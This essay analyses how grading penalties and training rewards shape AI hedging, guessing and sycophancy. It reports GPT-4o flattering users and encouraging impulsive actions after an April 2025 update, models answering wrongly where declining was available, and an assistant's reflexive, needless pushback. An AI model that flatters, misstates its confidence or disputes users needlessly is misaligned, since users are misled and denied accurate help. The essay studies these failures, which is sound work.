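Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer. The table shows what it can expect under four penalties.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Better choice |
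|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

A penalty of 9 would also make a model withhold an answer it was 85% sure of. That is sensible when the question is about the dose of a dangerous drug. But when a user wants the name of a film and can look it up in seconds, an answer with an 85% chance of being right is useful, and the grading has made the model hedge needlessly. The doctor who orders a needless scan has a similar problem, because her own penalty for a mistake is out of proportion to the test's benefit to the patient.

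Kalai and colleagues argue that the instructions should state the penalty for wrong answers. A single model could then answer more cautiously on some tasks than on others. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to use one level of caution for every task, which will be wrong for some users.

Human raters also discourage hedging. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so training on their preferences can teach a model to sound sure whether or not it is right.

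### How often current models guess

If today's assistants were generally too cautious, they should seldom guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a benchmark of factual questions on business, law, health, software and other subjects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partial + unanswered)

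The rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model did not get right. In autumn 2026 the lowest rate was 4%, for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at maximum effort, answered more questions correctly than any other model, 68%, but scored only 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, was therefore about 69% (22 of 32). Leading models thus differ greatly, and not all of them err toward caution. The table compares these two models per 100 questions. The figures for Gemini 4 Carbon follow from its score and hallucination rate, and do not add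 up exactly because of rounding.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Unanswered or partly answered | 37 | 10 |
| Score with no penalty | 59 | 68 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 54 | 46 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 45 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 gets more questions right, so it scores higher than the other model when there is no penalty for wrong answers. It scores lower with a penalty of 1, and much lower with a penalty of 3. The last row assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if it were told about the higher penalty.

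A low hallucination rate does not show that a model has the right amount of caution. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. In an earlier 2026 ranking from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Hedging can also lower the rate. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and leaves 20 unanswered. Its rate is 50%. If it also declined 20 of the questions it would have got right, it would make as many mistakes as before, but its rate would fall to 33%. To measure hedging, testers would have to make models answer the questions they had declined and count how many they got right.

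Even with these reservations, models have improved. When Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* introduced the benchmark in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one.

Models also guess when a question leaves out facts they need. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, worry about people who go to court without a lawyer and may not know which facts to mention. They cite a 2025 study in which models silently assumed the missing details and answered 41.1% of the time. They also cite Kirichenko and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning models for reasoning made them worse at declining unanswerable questions, by 24% on average. Reasoning helped in the medical study, but there Watanabe and colleagues switched reasoning on and off and forced a choice between two cases, so they measured whether a model could recognise missing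 information. A model may recognise it and still answer, particularly if training has rewarded it only for correct answers.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of a widely used assistant was flattery. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

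OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models with several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

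Unlike the raters in Sharma and colleagues' study, people who press a thumbs-up button judge answers to their own questions, often about their own opinions and plans, so they have more reason to reward agreement. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI made the same mistake in its checks before the release. The standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because the users liked the model, a decision it later called wrong.

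OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and revise its training and the model's instructions to discourage flattery. It also said it would treat problems with personality, reliability or deception as reasons to delay a release, even when other measurements looked good. Neither statement mentions a test for the opposite error, such as rejecting a correct claim or withholding a warranted conclusion.

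### What developers ask for

The episode occurred even though OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy. The Spec sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and its principles include honesty and transparency. OpenAI concluded that stating such goals is not enough without strong tests.

A 2026 Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by Willison in *31 posts tagged “ai-personality”*, used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy. The classifier checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user wanted to hear. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

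Only the rule about praise clearly covers errors in both directions, since an assistant can praise an idea too little or too much. Unless the classifier also considers whether the user was right, an assistant that disputed everything could do well on the other three rules. The classifier might also mark Claude down for changing its position in response to a good argument. The high figures for relationships and spirituality are harder to interpret than rates of factual error, because the assistant often has only the user's account of a quarrel, and religious beliefs have no answer key. An assistant that pushed back more often in these conversations would look less sycophantic but might not give better advice.

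### Reports of reflexive disagreement

By spring 2026, some users were complaining that ChatGPT had become argumentative. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT's New Pushback Habit Looks Like an Overcorrection on Sycophancy* (2026) reports that ChatGPT inserted phrases such as "to push back on what you said slightly", sometimes when the user was factually correct. The article attributes this to OpenAI's efforts to reduce flattery. It gives no counts or transcripts, and OpenAI had not commented by April.

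These reports are anecdotes with several possible explanations. People notice an unwelcome objection more than a routine agreement, and some who complained may have been wrong. The objection may also be only a matter of phrasing. OLMo-2 7B often opened with an apology and then kept its answer. An assistant could similarly open with an objection and then agree with everything the user said, which would be irritating but not misleading.

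The available measurements mostly concern style. *Measuring Personality Drift Across LLM Model Versions*, a small self-published comparison, gave GPT-5.5 a slightly higher score for hedging, but the 0.6-point difference was below the test's own threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to begin with context and caveats, while Claude Opus 4.6 began with the answer. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro no longer showed this difference. These results do not suggest that assistants in general are becoming more evasive. A larger benchmark from Artificial Analysis covers 30 personality traits, but it measures how models communicate and not whether they are correct, so it cannot show whether a disagreement was needless, which depends partly on whether the user was right.

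### Whether training against sycophancy causes hedging

Efforts to reduce flattery could plausibly increase hedging. If raters prefer confident answers, training on their approval discourages hedging as well as disagreement. A developer who gives approval less weight to reduce flattery would therefore discourage both less. The model might then admit ignorance more readily, which would be an improvement, or more often withhold conclusions it could support.

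None of the evidence on hedging tests whether training against sycophancy causes it. Watanabe and colleagues found that irrelevant text affected the same model very differently with reasoning on and off, so training against sycophancy cannot account for that difference. Xu and colleagues compared finished models that differ in many ways. The experiments that did train models against sycophancy found that it can reduce warranted updating, but they scored which answer a model gave and did not measure whether it withheld one. Comparing successive versions of ChatGPT would not isolate the effect either, because developers change many things at once, and some changes, such as training for reasoning, may make models less willing to decline a question.

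Researchers could combine two existing methods to test whether training a model to resist pressure makes it hedge or improves its calibration. They would train the model as Ma and colleagues did, then show it the medical cases one at a time, with "not enough information" as a possible answer. A model that had learned to hedge would choose that answer more often for cases that contain enough information to decide. If the model chose it more often only for cases that lack that information, the training would have made it better calibrated.
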